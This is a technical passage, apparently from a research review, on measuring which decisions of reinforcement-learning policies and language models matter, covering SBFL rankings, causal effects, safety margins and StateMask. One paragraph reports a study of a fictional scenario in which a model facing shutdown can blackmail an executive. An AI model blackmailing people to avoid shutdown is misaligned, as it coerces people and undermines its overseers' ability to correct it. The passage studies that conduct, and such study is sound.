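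The percentages are therefore best read as upper limits, subject to noise in the tests, because a better ranking might have found a pruned policy that needed less of the original policy. Measured by steps, the random ranking did better than SBFL in Phoenix, keeping 92% compared with 97%. It was also one percentage point better in Seaquest, and the two tied in Battle Zone.

### Why visit frequency looks strong by states

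A pruned policy that keeps the original decisions in the most frequently visited states covers the most steps per state kept. It can earn nearly the full reward with few states simply because it rarely takes the default action. Pouget and colleagues plot results for CartPole and Krull, where ranking states by visit frequency did well when measured by the number of states kept, but much worse when measured by the number of steps that used the original decisions. They conclude that the most frequently visited states are not necessarily the most important.

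The SBFL rankings seem to benefit from the same effect in many Atari games. This is easiest to see at the 50% target, which pruned policies reached in 21 games:

| Median over 21 Atari games, 50% target | SBFL | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Share of states kept | 22% | 81% |
| Share of steps kept | 65% | 70% |

SBFL needs roughly a quarter as much of the policy as random pruning when measured by states, but almost as much when measured by steps. A random selection includes common and rare states alike, so its two percentages stay close together. SBFL must have favoured states that the agent visits often, since 22% of the states could hardly account for 65% of the steps otherwise. In some games SBFL kept clearly fewer steps than random pruning, with 20% compared with 57% in Krull and 50% compared with 74% in Phoenix. But it kept more steps in five of the 21 games, and the largest gap was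 in Battle Zone, with 76% compared with 42%.

The pass conditions may be part of the reason. In 11 of the 14 games with a threshold of 0, scores cannot fall below zero, so no run can fail if a reward of exactly 0 counts as a pass, as it does in the appendix. Without failures, a version of Wong-II that favors decisions made in passing runs would just count, for each state, the runs in which the agent took the policy's action. This count is effectively visit frequency, reduced by about a fifth by the substitutions. Under the main text's stricter wording, runs that score 0 would fail, so the actual mix of passes and failures may have been less extreme.

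For the state column, visit frequency would have been a stronger baseline than random order, but the paper's tables omit it. *Clustered Policy Decision Ranking* (Levin and Chockler, 2024) compared SBFL, visit frequency and random order again while testing a new method that ranks groups of states. This was not an independent check, because Chockler also worked on the 2021 paper. The 2024 paper shows curves for Krull and for Bowling, an Atari game outside the original 23. These two games were chosen because the new method did well on them.

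In Krull, visit frequency again did well by states and poorly by steps. In Bowling, it beat SBFL by states and was competitive by steps, reaching 95% of the reward sooner than the best of the new rankings. Frequently visited states are therefore sometimes the ones that matter. Levin and Chockler recommend trying several kinds of ranking on each policy, because none was best everywhere.

### Boxing and the states nobody ranked

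A pruned policy takes the default action in any state that never came up in the ranking runs, so it can behave differently from the original even if it keeps the original action in every ranked state. This matters little in CartPole, where the abstraction leaves few states and 5,000 runs visit most of them, but a great deal when the abstraction still distinguishes an enormous number of screens.

In Boxing, three quarters of the states that the pruned policies reached had no rank, so the agent mostly took the default action of repeating its previous one. Even with every ranked state kept, it regained only 30% of the original performance. The original policy beat its opponent by 97.8 points on average, so the best pruned policy led by about 29. Repeating actions probably also steered the boxer into more unfamiliar positions, where it took the default again.

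We can therefore learn little from the failure in Boxing about how many of the policy's decisions matter, since most of them never got a score. Pouget and colleagues suggest doing more ranking runs, using a coarser abstraction, or letting the original policy act in unranked states. The third remedy would guarantee full performance when all ranked states are kept. But in Boxing the original policy would then choose the action in most steps, so the share of steps kept would be high whatever the ranking.

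### An abstraction written for Breakout

The specialised abstraction for Breakout replaces the shrunken picture of the screen with the positions of the ball and the paddle, rounded to the nearest ten pixels. This leaves out the bricks and merges screens that look different but require much the same play. The policy still receives the whole screen, because the abstraction only determines which entry in the ranking applies.

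In the 2020 preprint, whether a pruned policy could regain 90% of the original performance depended on the abstraction. With the general-purpose abstraction, none did, and regaining half required 90% of the states. With the ball-and-paddle abstraction, a pruned policy reached 90% with 57% of the states and 51% of the steps.

The 2021 experiments used a different trained policy, and this time the general-purpose abstraction reached the 90% target. With either abstraction, the pruned policy needed no more states or steps to reach 90% of the performance than to reach 50%, so the ball-and-paddle version again kept a larger share of the states but a smaller share of the steps. An abstraction with fewer, broader states can easily need a larger percentage of them.

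The specialised abstraction also omits the ball's direction, though it records the ball's position. A ball at a given height may be falling towards the paddle, when the next move matters, or rising away from it, when the player has time to spare. Adding the direction might allow further pruning. But writing such an abstraction requires knowing which features of the game matter, and an analyst may be using the ranking to find that out.

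### Choices that make pruning look easier

Three features of the analysis tend to lower the published percentages. The most direct is that the SBFL curve takes the best of the four formulas at each point. Suppose the pruned policies from all four formulas would earn 88% of the reward in the long run, and each measured average has a standard error of 3 points. If the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped, the best of the four will average about 91% and appear to meet the 90% target. The analysis does not pick the best of four rankings for the random baseline.

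The curves also show the best result achieved at a given share or any smaller one. If one pruned policy earns 70% of the reward with 30% of the states and another earns 60% with 35%, the curve shows 70% at both points. Pouget and colleagues introduced this rule because restoring more decisions sometimes lowers the reward. The rule is sensible in practice, since an analyst would choose the better policy. However, each additional policy compared is another chance for one to get a high average by luck, and the paper does not describe retesting the best policies on new runs.

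The researchers apply these rules separately to states and to steps, so the two percentages in a table row may come from different pruned policies. For example, Ochiai might give the shortest list of states while Tarantula gives the lowest share of steps. The pruned policy with the fewest states may then follow the original policy at more steps than the table suggests.

The percentages are also fairly coarse. In the Atari games, every SBFL share of states reported with a margin of zero is a multiple of ten, which suggests that the researchers tested shares in increments of ten percentage points. Breakout has the same figures, 10% of states and 54% of steps, for the 50% and 90% targets. The smallest share they tested was probably 10%, which was enough for both targets, so a shorter list might have worked.

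None of this is likely to explain the CartPole result, where SBFL kept 22% of the steps and random order kept 69%. But it could matter for differences of a few points, which are common in the Atari results.

### Replacing decisions with random actions

Pouget and colleagues repeated the experiments in MiniGrid, CartPole and 17 of the Atari games with random actions as the default. The table shows how the share of steps kept at 90% of the performance changed in eight of these environments.

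| Environment | Default: repeat the previous action | Default: random action |
|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid | 76% | 72% |
| CartPole | 22% | 61% |
| Pong | 42% | 96% |
| Breakout | 54% | 95% |
| Phoenix | 97% | 71% |
| Berzerk | 88% | Not reached |
| Qbert | 84% | Not reached |
| Riverraid | 99% | Not reached |

The share rose by 54 points in Pong and by 41 in Breakout. In both games, the player moves a paddle into position, often by holding one direction for several steps. Repeating the previous action continues this movement, but a random action may interrupt or reverse it. In Phoenix, the share fell by 26 points. In Berzerk, Qbert and Riverraid, no pruned policy regained 90% of the performance with the random default, though some had done so with the repeated action. In Road Runner, pruned policies no longer regained even 50%.

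In ten Atari games, the pruned policy still reached 90% with random actions as the default. In all of them except Phoenix, the original policy chose the action at 95% or more of the steps. In Pong, the SBFL ranking needed the original policy at more steps than the random ranking, which needed it at only 89%.

The paper describes most of the differences as small, at ten points or less, and says the choice of default does not affect its conclusions. An error in its comparison table makes the results look more stable than they were. For the Atari games, the column for changes in the share of steps at the 50% target repeats the changes in the share of states. Recalculating the column from the underlying results gives a change of more than ten points in nine of the 15 games that reached the target with both defaults. The largest increases were 31 points in Pong, 28 in Assault and 23 in Space Invaders.

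One of the paper's conclusions holds with either default. In every environment where the SBFL ranking and random order both reach the target performance, the SBFL ranking does so with a smaller share of states. But the number of decisions an analyst can replace depends strongly on which default replaces them. In Pong, calling the policy "mostly replaceable" would be correct for only one of the two defaults.

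### Follow-ups since 2021

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the 23-game experiment, whose results date from 2021. The closest thing to a repeat on new policies is the change between the preprint and the final paper. The preprint covered eight Atari games, using policies the researchers had trained with the Rainbow algorithm.

The Pong results in the preprint and the final paper are fairly comparable, because both list the same pass condition, mutation rate, default action and number of ranking runs. The two policies also played about equally well, winning by 6.5 and 6.7 points. Yet at 90% of the performance, the pruned policy kept 89% of the steps in the preprint and 42% in the final paper. With random pruning, the share also fell, from 99% to 78%. Much of the difference therefore seems to come from the policies themselves, so a percentage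 measured on one Pong policy may not apply to another that earns the same reward.

Two papers from 2026 develop related ideas but do not repeat the test. *VoxelSBFL* (2026) applies SBFL to vision-language-action models, which control robots using camera images and written instructions. It divides the robot's workspace into small cubes, records which cubes the tip of the arm passes through in each run, and scores each cube by how often the runs that pass through it fail. It uses these scores to predict failures in new runs. Because the method counts visits and does not substitute actions, a high score shows where the arm tends to go in failed runs, but not whether a different action there would have helped.

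*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) starts with policies that are already decision trees. Its algorithm tries to remove nodes in batches, starting with those visited least often during runs, and removes them only if the measured reward doesn't fall below a minimum that depends on the analyst's tolerance. Unlike the pruned policies of 2021, the result is a smaller policy that needs no separate list of states.

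## Measuring the effect of changing one decision

Random substitution estimates the importance of every decision from a single batch of runs. A more direct experiment tests one decision at a time. The experimenter puts the policy in a state, changes its action there, lets the policy continue, and compares the outcome with the outcomes of unchanged runs. As with random substitution, any systematic difference in outcomes is an effect of the change.

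The experiment needs either a simulator that can save and restore a state or a deterministic environment, where the same actions always lead to the same states. If the simulator can't restore states, the experimenter can restart the run and replay the earlier actions, which gives the same result but takes longer.

### The causal effect of an action

McNamee and Chockler used this idea to rank decisions in 2021. They define the causal effect of taking action a in state s, which the agent reaches at step t, as

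C(s, a) = V(a at step t) − average of V(a′ at step t) over random actions a′

Here V(a at step t) is the expected return, counted from the start of the run, of an agent that takes action a at step t and follows the policy at all other steps. If C is zero, the policy's choice brings no more reward than a random one. A negative C means a random action would do better on average, which suggests a mistake in the policy.

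In the L-shaped corridor, C ranks the decisions very differently from a comparison with "repeat the previous action". Suppose again that the exit gives a reward of 1 and γ is 0.9, and that the agent can move in four directions. Without any change, the agent gets out on the tenth move, for a return of 0.9⁹, or 0.387. If its action at the corner is random instead, one of the four moves is correct, two hit a wall and delay the exit by one step, and one leads back and delays it by two. The expected return falls to 0.350, so C is 0.038. Every other cell after the start has the same mix of moves, so its C is also 0.038. At the start, three of the four moves hit a wall, so C is 0.029.

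The turn therefore ties with eight moves that only continue in a straight line, and the first move ranks last. Yet if the default "repeat the previous action" applies on every visit, the turn and the first move are the only decisions that matter. The policy quickly recovers from a single wrong action in any cell, so C would be zero everywhere if the outcome were only whether the agent gets out.

McNamee and Chockler tested their ranking in 20 MiniGrid environments where the agent has to reach a goal and a single wrong move into lava can end the episode. With random actions as the default, they compared pruned policies built from this ranking with those built from an SBFL ranking. They report that the two performed comparably on average, with no overall improvement. They call the results preliminary and do not give the number of runs behind each estimate, so we can't tell which method needs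 fewer runs for the same quality. Pruning is also an imperfect test of C, because C measures one replacement at a time and can miss decisions that compensate for each other.

McNamee and Chockler argue that their method is nevertheless "more direct and interpretable". This is true compared with the four SBFL formulas, since a C of 0.3 means that the choice yields 0.3 more units of reward than a random action. But the pass rates in the SBFL counts also give an interpretable loss, so the method has a much smaller advantage over random substitution itself.

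Averaging over random actions also hides how the loss is spread across individual actions, which an analyst may want to know. Suppose one of three available actions leads into lava and the other two are equally good. The average loss is a third of the reward, the same as if all three actions were survivable and two of them each lost half the reward. Listing the loss for each action separately would distinguish these cases. McNamee and Chockler did not test whether people understand a policy better from C than from SBFL scores.

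### Several random actions in a row

One way to keep the policy from repairing the damage at once is to change several actions in succession. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, define the "true criticality" of a moment t as the expected return lost when the agent acts randomly for n steps and then goes back to its policy:

c(t, n) = expected return under the policy − expected return with random actions at steps t to t + n − 1

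Both returns count rewards from step t onwards. When n is 1, this is essentially McNamee and Chockler's causal effect, except for the discounting of the steps before t.

Grushin and colleagues considered measuring the spread of the returns instead, but found that it can rank states in the wrong order. In their example, an agent has 21 actions and the policy picks one worth 100 points. If the other 20 are all worth −100, a random action scores about 190 points less than the policy's choice on average. If the 21 actions are spread evenly from −100 to 100, the average loss is only 100 points, but the variance is twice as large.

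To estimate true criticality, their program saves the state at step t and runs the policy once without changes, which is enough in a deterministic game. It then restores the state repeatedly, takes n random actions each time, lets the policy continue and averages the results. To save computation, the program stops each run after 459 steps, because at a γ of 0.99 any later reward counts for less than 1% of its undiscounted value. It also stops repeating once it has done at least ten repetitions and the 95% margin of error is within 0.2 units of reward.

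The researchers tested two agents in Pong and two in Beamrider, an Atari shooting game. In each game, one agent used APE-X, a training algorithm that estimates action values, and the other used A3C, which outputs a probability for each action. For the A3C agent in Beamrider, a single random action had very little effect at most points in the game, but 16 in a row usually did noticeable damage.

More random actions do not always do more harm. In Pong, the APE-X agent sometimes remained in unfamiliar situations after the random actions ended and lost a second point there. In some cases this was more likely after 16 random actions than after 32. The choice of n therefore affects the ranking, as does the choice of default action.

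### From a quick proxy to a safety margin

True criticality takes too many simulated runs to compute while an agent is operating. Grushin and colleagues therefore pair it with a proxy that can be computed almost instantly from the outputs of the agent's network. For APE-X, the proxy is the gap between the highest and lowest estimated action values in the current state. For A3C, it is the gap between the highest and lowest log action probabilities. A large gap suggests that the choice matters, though the network can be wrong. The proxy requires access to the network's outputs, which measuring true criticality does not.

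The safety margin translates the proxy into a number of random actions that the agent can afford. Its calculation has four steps:

1. For each agent, the program measures the proxy and the true criticality at one moment in each of 1,000 games, with n set to 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. It picks half of the moments at random and half so as to cover the whole range of proxy values.
2. It removes the 5% of moments with the highest proxy values, where data are sparse, and smooths the rest into a continuous distribution.
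3. For each proxy value and each n, it reads off the 95th percentile of true criticality, the loss that 95% of such moments do not exceed.
4. The user sets a tolerable loss, ζ. The safety margin is the largest tested n for which this percentile stays within ζ, provided it also does so for every smaller n tested.

Suppose the percentiles at the current proxy value are 0.1 for one random action, 0.3 for two, 0.7 for four and 1.6 for eight. The margin is then two actions with a tolerance of 0.5 and four with a tolerance of 1. The margin can be useful even when the proxy is rather inaccurate, because a poor proxy widens the range of possible losses. This makes the margin smaller, but safe situations may then look dangerous.

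The estimated percentiles were reliable on moments that the researchers had set aside. Across the four agents and six values of n, the loss stayed below the estimated 95th percentile in 93% to 100% of 200 test cases. This guarantee applies to the average over many moments, so the 5% of exceptions may include the situations that an overseer most needs to know about.

Grushin and colleagues also checked whether the margins shrink before an agent loses a game of Beamrider. The table gives the average margins over 100 games.

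| Tolerated loss | Agent | One step before the loss | Two steps before | Four steps before | Average over all steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | APE-X | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | A3C | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 3.09 |
| 1.0 | APE-X | 2.00 | 2.50 | 4.50 | 4.72 |
| 1.0 | A3C | 2.48 | 4.00 | 3.42 | 9.20 |

Four steps before the loss, the A3C agent's margin was already well below average, but the APE-X agent's stayed close to normal until the last two steps. Even four steps last well under a second at normal playing speed, so a human overseer would have almost no time to react.

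The paper's most prominent figure is that 47% of the A3C agent's losses fall within the lowest 5% of safety margins. The researchers conclude that supervising 5% of decisions could prevent about half of the losses. They measured the proxy value just before each loss and found that it was among the top 5% of all proxy values in 47% of games. For APE-X, the share was 22%. Both shares are far above the 5% expected by chance, but nobody intervened in these games, and a better action one step before the end may not have saved the agent.

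These losses also show a limit of true criticality. If a policy is about to make a fatal mistake, random actions can hardly make things worse, so true criticality is low at that moment. Grushin and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the proxy being high anyway, because the network has learned from similar situations that the choice matters. The warning before a loss therefore comes largely from the network's own estimates. An analyst who compares a policy only with random behaviour can miss the policy's worst decisions, unless they also look for negative values.

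### What precise measurements cost

Measuring decisions one at a time takes a great many runs. Suppose the outcome is pass or fail and both versions of the decision lead to a pass about half the time. With n runs for each version, the standard error of the difference between the two pass rates is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / n + 0.5 × 0.5 / n) = √(0.5 / n)

A standard error of 0.01, or one percentage point, requires n = 0.5 / 0.01² = 5,000. That means 10,000 runs for one decision and 10 million for 1,000 states.

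Pouget and colleagues used a total of 5,000 runs for all states in MiniGrid, and computing the ranking took 28 minutes and 40 seconds. At the same speed, 10 million runs would take about 40 days. It would actually take somewhat less time, because runs that begin from a saved state skip the steps before it.

Random substitution needs fewer runs because each run provides evidence about every state it visits. A state that comes up in all 5,000 MiniGrid runs gets the default in about 1,000 of them and the policy's action in 4,000. If the pass rates are near one half, the standard error of the difference is 1.8 percentage points, nearly as small as in the direct experiment. For a state that comes up in only 100 runs, it is 12.5 points. Using the smaller suite therefore mostly reduces precision for rarely visited states. Saving and restoring states has a clear advantage there, because the experimenter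 can return to a rare state as often as needed.

The 10 million runs are also more than most analysts would need. A decision that changes the pass rate from 90% to 10% stands out after 20 runs of each version, when the standard error is just under 10 points. Analysts need more precision mainly to rank decisions with small effects. An analyst could start with 200 runs of each version, for a standard error of 5 points. That takes 400,000 runs for 1,000 states. Measuring the 50 most promising decisions again with 10,000 new runs each would add 500,000. The total of 900,000 is less than a tenth of the 10 million, but the rough first pass may miss some decisions with modest effects.

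If the policy, the environment and the default are all deterministic, one run of each version from a saved state gives the exact effect. An abstract state covers many different situations, so measuring its importance still requires sampling several of them. When outcomes depend on chance, using the same random events in both runs can make the estimate more precise. If the paired outcomes have a correlation of 0.8, for example, 1,000 pairs give the same precision as 5,000 independent runs of each version.

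Grushin and colleagues measured 1,000 moments for each of four agents at six values of n, with at least ten random trials each, for a total of at least 240,000 runs. The runs took about a week on a desktop computer with one graphics processor.

### Resampling the steps of a language model

Since 2025, researchers have applied the same kind of experiment to language models, changing a sentence of reasoning or a command instead of a move in a game. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues studied the reasoning that a 14-billion-parameter model writes before it answers a mathematics problem in *Thought Anchors* (2025). They chose ten problems that the model solves between 25% and 75% of the time and took one correct and one incorrect solution for each. The 20 solutions averaged 144 sentences.

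To test a sentence, the researchers had the model continue 100 times from just before it and 100 times from just after it. From the first set, they kept only the runs in which the model replaced the sentence with one of clearly different meaning, then compared the two sets' distributions of final answers. The runs that start after one sentence are reused as the runs that start before the next, which halves the number of runs needed. With 100 runs in each set, the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points near a 50% success rate, and it grows when few of the replacements differ in meaning.

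Sentences that set out a plan or express doubt about an earlier step had more influence on the answer than sentences that calculate or recall facts. Calculations made up 33% of all sentences, compared with 16% for plans and 14% for expressions of doubt. A second, smaller model showed the same pattern. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Its reasoning was leading to 20, five digits times four, until its thirteenth sentence began converting the number to decimal. Its chance of reaching the correct answer, 19, then rose sharply.

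These experiments test reasoning steps rather than comparing actions with a fixed default. As in *CARL*, the model itself generates the replacements, so we cannot tell from a high score whether a simple standard sentence would have worked just as well.

The model can also undo a replacement by making the same point a few sentences later, much as the agent in the corridor makes the turn one step late. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by resampling repeatedly until the idea no longer returned. In a fictional scenario where a model facing shutdown can blackmail an executive, single replacements made all types of sentence seem about equally important. When the researchers counted only continuations in which the idea never returned, plans had a notably larger effect than other sentences, while statements about self-preservation had almost none. This selection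 makes the effect of removing an idea harder to isolate, because continuations that avoid the idea throughout may differ in other ways too. A mutant execution avoids this problem by imposing the default on every visit.

Even one replacement per decision can be enough for training. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a coding agent by restoring the state of a software project at up to four points in each run. At each point, the agent took a different action and continued to the end once. The difference between the two final results served as the training signal for the original action. On average, this signal equals the value of the original action minus that of the alternatives, as in McNamee and Chockler's C. Here, however, the alternatives come from the agent's own policy and exclude the original action.

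A single comparison of this kind can only give −1, 0 or 1, which is far too noisy to rank one decision, but much of the noise averages out over 24,000 training runs. The agent solved 41.7% of the tasks on a standard software repair test, compared with 36.7% for an agent given ordinary training for the same length of time.

Macar and colleagues similarly used few runs per sentence when they studied how a model decides whether to invite a job applicant to an interview. They generated 500 lines of reasoning for each version of a résumé and resampled only once from each sentence. They then sorted the sentences for each résumé into 32 groups by meaning and averaged the effects within each group. As with a state abstraction, the averages are more precise than estimates for single sentences, but they can hide differences between the sentences in a group.

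## Finding groups of decisions that matter together

The car with two braking points showed that changing one decision at a time can miss decisions that back each other up. Suppose an analyst wants to find such pairs in the policy of an agent that goes through two junctions in a building on every run. At each junction, the policy makes a short detour to pick up a key, and either key opens the exit. The default action is to keep going straight, and a run passes if the agent gets out.

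Replacing either detour alone with the default has no effect, because the agent still picks up the other key, but replacing both makes every run fail.

At a mutation rate μ of 0.2, 1,000 runs with random substitution split roughly like this:

| | Second detour kept | Second detour replaced |
|---|---|---|
| First detour kept | 640 runs, all pass | 160 runs, all pass |
| First detour replaced | 160 runs, all pass | 40 runs, all fail |

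Runs fail 20% of the time if they replace the first detour and never if they keep it. Each detour gets an Ochiai score of 0.45, compared with 0.09 for a state that every run visits but that doesn't affect the outcome.

If the exit had two locks and the agent needed both keys, the detours would again get equal scores, this time 0.75. To tell the two buildings apart, an analyst can calculate an interaction from the four groups of runs:

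interaction = loss from replacing both − loss from replacing only the first − loss from replacing only the second

With one lock, this is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1, and with two locks, it is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. A positive interaction means that either decision can make up for the loss of the other, and a negative interaction means that the agent needs both.

The ranking runs already contain the data for this calculation, but 1,000 states form 499,500 pairs, and even two states that every run visits get the default together in only 4% of runs. Larger groups are even harder to find. If any one of k keys opens the exit, replacing one detour raises the failure rate by μ^(k−1). At a μ of 0.2, that is 20 percentage points for two keys, 4 for three and 0.8 for four. At a μ of 0.8, it is 80, 64 and 51 points. But a high μ makes it much harder to find decisions that are all necessary. If the agent needs all k keys,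 the effect is (1 − μ)^(k−1), which at a μ of 0.8 is only 20 points for two keys and 4 for three.

### Adding up the losses of a pruned policy

The performance difference lemma (Kakade and Langford, 2002) gives the exact loss from replacing any set of decisions. *RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses it to analyse policies with random actions mixed in, and the lemma also applies to pruned policies.

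Let V and Q be the values under the original policy. In a run of the pruned policy, the agent visits states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, takes actions a₀, a₁, a₂ and collects rewards r₀, r₁, r₂. The differences γᵗV(sₜ) − γᵗ⁺¹V(sₜ₊₁) add up to V(s₀), because all the terms in between cancel. Subtracting the discounted rewards gives

V(s₀) − return = sum over t of γᵗ × [V(sₜ) − rₜ − γV(sₜ₊₁)]

By definition, the expected value of rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) is Q(sₜ, aₜ). Averaging over many runs of the pruned policy therefore gives

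loss = expected sum over t of γᵗ × [V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ, aₜ)]

The bracket averages zero wherever the pruned policy follows the original. Each visit to a state where the default d replaces the policy's action therefore adds the only remaining term, V(s) − Q(s, d), which is the loss from a single replacement.

We can check this in the L-shaped corridor, where pushing against the wall once at the corner reduces the return by 0.0729. An agent that pushes forever loses this amount at every step, discounted by 0.9 each time, for a total of 0.0729 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.729, which is the entire value of being at the corner. Small gaps can add up in the same way elsewhere. With a γ of 0.99, a gap of 0.01 at every step can reduce the return by 1.

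So the single losses add up, but only over the states that the pruned policy visits. Measurements along the original policy's path may cover quite different states. In the building with one lock, the gap at the second junction is 0 if the agent already has a key and 1 if it does not. The original policy always arrives with a key, so an experimenter who changes one decision in an otherwise normal run never sees the gap of 1.

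The result also depends on the state abstraction. If the abstraction ignores what the agent is carrying, it merges the two situations at the second junction. If it records the keys, "second junction without a key" becomes a separate state with a perfect Ochiai score of 1. A pruned policy that keeps the original action only in this state passes every run.

The lemma also explains why restoring a decision can lower the reward. Suppose a policy turns off the main road at a fork, takes a winding shortcut and earns 0.9 for arriving early. Staying on the main road, which has no bends, earns 0.6. The default action is to drive straight on, and rewards are not discounted.

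| Decisions kept | What happens | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | The car takes the main road | 0.6 |
| The fork | The car leaves the shortcut at the first bend | 0 |
| The fork and the bends | The car completes the shortcut | 0.9 |

The gap is 0.3 at the fork and 0.9 at the first bend. If the default replaces every decision, the car never reaches the bend and loses only 0.3. Restoring the policy's decision at the fork removes that loss but takes the car to the bend, where the default loses far more. Restoring a decision can therefore increase the total loss, even though the policy's decision is at least as good as the default in every state.

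An analyst cannot easily use the lemma to pick the best set of decisions, because each new set changes which states the pruned policy visits, and the analyst needs to know V and Q at those states. Practical methods instead look for promising groups and then test them.

### Clustering states that appear in the same runs

Levin and Chockler suspect that a single state is seldom very important by itself in a complex environment. Their black-box method looks for clusters of states that tend to occur together in successful or unsuccessful runs:

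1. The program draws random substitutions as in the SBFL method, but it keeps the same choices for several runs and averages their reward. It collects one suite of such samples at a high mutation rate, such as 0.8, and another at the corresponding low rate, 0.2.
2. For each successful sample in the high-rate suite, it lists the states in which the agent followed the policy. For each unsuccessful sample in the low-rate suite, it lists the states in which the agent took the default.
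3. It gives each state a weight in each list.
4. It applies principal component analysis, a statistical technique that finds combinations of quantities that vary together. Each component assigns a coefficient to every state.
5. For each of the leading components, it forms a cluster from a fixed share of the states, namely those with the largest coefficients, whether positive or negative.
6. It runs a pruned policy that keeps only the decisions in one cluster, repeats this for every cluster, and ranks the clusters by average reward.

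The weights in step 3 adapt TF-IDF, a formula from text search that favours words common in one document but rare in the rest. Here each list is a document and each state is a word. The weight of a state in a list that contains it is

weight = (R² − T) / log_δ(n + δ)

R is the sample's average reward, scaled to run from 0 to 1 across the suite. T is 0 in the high-rate suite and 1 in the low-rate suite. The formula also uses n, the number of lists in the suite that contain the state, and δ, which controls how strongly common states are marked down. If δ is 10 and a state appears in 90 lists, the denominator is 2. The state's weight is then 0.81 / 2, or about 0.41, in a high-rate sample with an R of 0.9. In a low-rate sample with an R of 0.1, it is (0.01 − 1) / 2, or about −0.50. Ordinary TF-IDF gives almost no weight to a word that occurs in every document, which would be a mistake for a decision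 that every successful run needs.

Levin and Chockler intend to give large weights to states in small groups that brought a high reward. However, the printed formula does not include the size of the group, so a state gets the same weight whether its group contains five other decisions or five hundred.

The building with one lock shows why it can help to combine the suites. In the low-rate suite, a sample fails only if the default replaces both detours, so both appear in every list. If all failed samples earn the same reward, the detours' weights never vary, and principal component analysis cannot detect the pair because it relies on variation. When the program analyses both suites together, the two detours have positive weights in many high-rate lists and negative weights in all the low-rate ones, so their weights vary strongly and in the same direction. Levin and Chockler compute separate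 clusters from the high-rate suite, the low-rate suite and both combined.

In Bowling, all three versions recovered the reward with noticeably fewer states than SBFL, though visit frequency needed even fewer. Measured by steps, the low-rate clusters mostly matched visit frequency and reached 80% of the reward in fewer steps. In Krull, all three versions again did better than SBFL when measured by states. The high-rate clusters did about as well as visit frequency on that measure and better than every other method when measured by steps.

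Levin and Chockler infer that Krull contains a set of states that are neither especially common nor important individually, but that together bring in much of the reward. This is plausible, but the comparison is confounded. Step 6 tests every cluster in a pruned policy, and the final comparison also uses the reward of pruned policies, while the SBFL ranking gets no such preliminary test. Some of the clusters' advantage may therefore come from this testing rather than from grouping the right states. Ranking random clusters in the same way would have been a useful control.

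Ranking clusters separately can also miss clusters that matter only together, just as ranking single decisions can miss such decisions. If the agent needs two keys and the detours to fetch them end up in different clusters, neither cluster alone gets it out of the building, so both rank low. Since every cluster contains the same share of the states, a cluster with a pair of decisions that would suffice by itself also contains many other decisions that may be irrelevant.

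In many of the Atari games, the clusters beat SBFL but not visit frequency, or the other way round.

### StateMask: learning where to act randomly

Another approach, *StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023), leaves the original policy unchanged and trains a second neural network, the mask network, to choose the substitutions. The mask network receives the same state as the policy. The agent takes the policy's action when the mask network outputs 0 and a random different action when it outputs 1. The importance of a state is the probability that the mask network outputs 0 there.

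Training treats the mask network as an agent in its own right and the original policy as part of its environment. The objective is

minimise |η(masked policy) − η(original policy)|

where η is the expected return. A constraint requires the mask to output 1 at least a certain share of the time, because a mask that never changed anything would meet the objective perfectly. Simply switching between raising and lowering the masked policy's return could make it oscillate around the target, so Cheng and colleagues derive an objective meant to shrink the difference at every update. They need to query the policy for actions, but not to read its network.

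StateMask handles interactions better than methods that change one decision at a time, because its mask network learns from runs in which it has randomised many decisions at once. It also needs no hand-written state abstraction, since a network can give similar scores to similar screens. But its scores mean something different from SBFL scores. A low score means only that the agent can do without the decision while it keeps the high-scoring ones. In the building with one lock, for example, the mask can randomise either detour as long as it leaves the other alone. Both solutions preserve the reward, so chance in training may determine which detour appears important. StateMask therefore suits an analyst who wants a short list of sufficient decisions, rather than every decision that could matter.

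Opposite effects can also cancel out. If randomising one decision gains a point and randomising another loses a point, the total stays the same, so the mask may mark both as unimportant. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

Tests of StateMask covered ten games, from CartPole and Pong to the strategy game StarCraft II and the card game DouDizhu. Across 500 runs per game, the masked policy's return differed from the original's by 5.17% on average. The difference was zero in CartPole and almost 15% in DouDizhu.

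The results do not show that most decisions in these games can be random. In training, a bonus with weight w replaces the constraint on the share of random actions. In the published settings, w is 0 in five of the ten games, including CartPole and StarCraft II, so training did not push the mask to randomise more steps in those games. Cheng and colleagues report the share of randomised steps for only two games, Pong and a wrestling-like contest between two simulated robots. Without that share, a small difference in return is weak evidence of how many decisions matter.

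### Testing the states a mask picks out

The fidelity test checks whether the steps with the highest scores really affect the outcome. For each of 500 recorded runs, the program marks the top 10% to 40% of steps and finds the longest unbroken stretch among them. It replays the run up to that stretch, takes random actions until the end of it and then returns control to the policy. The score is

fidelity = log(|change in reward| / largest possible change) − log(length of stretch / length of run)

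If taking random actions in 5% of the run changes the reward by half of the maximum, the score is log(0.5 / 0.05), or about 2.3. If it takes random actions in 25% of the run to produce the same change, the score is about 0.7. StateMask scored highest in all ten games. The other methods compared were EDGE, which fits a statistical model to recorded runs, and two methods based on value estimates. The comparison did not include an SBFL ranking.

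The test randomises a single stretch of the run, so it cannot confirm that decisions spread over the run matter together. If the two detours are far apart, the test disturbs only one, and the agent still gets out.

An attack on the policy comes closer to testing a scattered group of decisions. Cheng and colleagues used each method's scores to choose a fixed percentage of steps, disturbed the agent's actions at those steps, and measured how far the winning rate fell. The table gives the fall in percentage points for four games, along with the best result among the three earlier methods at each percentage of steps.

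| Game | StateMask, 10% of steps | Best earlier method, 10% | StateMask, 30% of steps | Best earlier method, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 84.9 | 63.0 | 86.9 | 71.1 |
| Breakthrough | 88.7 | 18.9 | 98.3 | 42.7 |
| Connect 4 | 35.4 | 33.3 | 85.5 | 82.7 |
| Kick-And-Defend | 28.4 | 28.3 | 74.1 | 74.3 |

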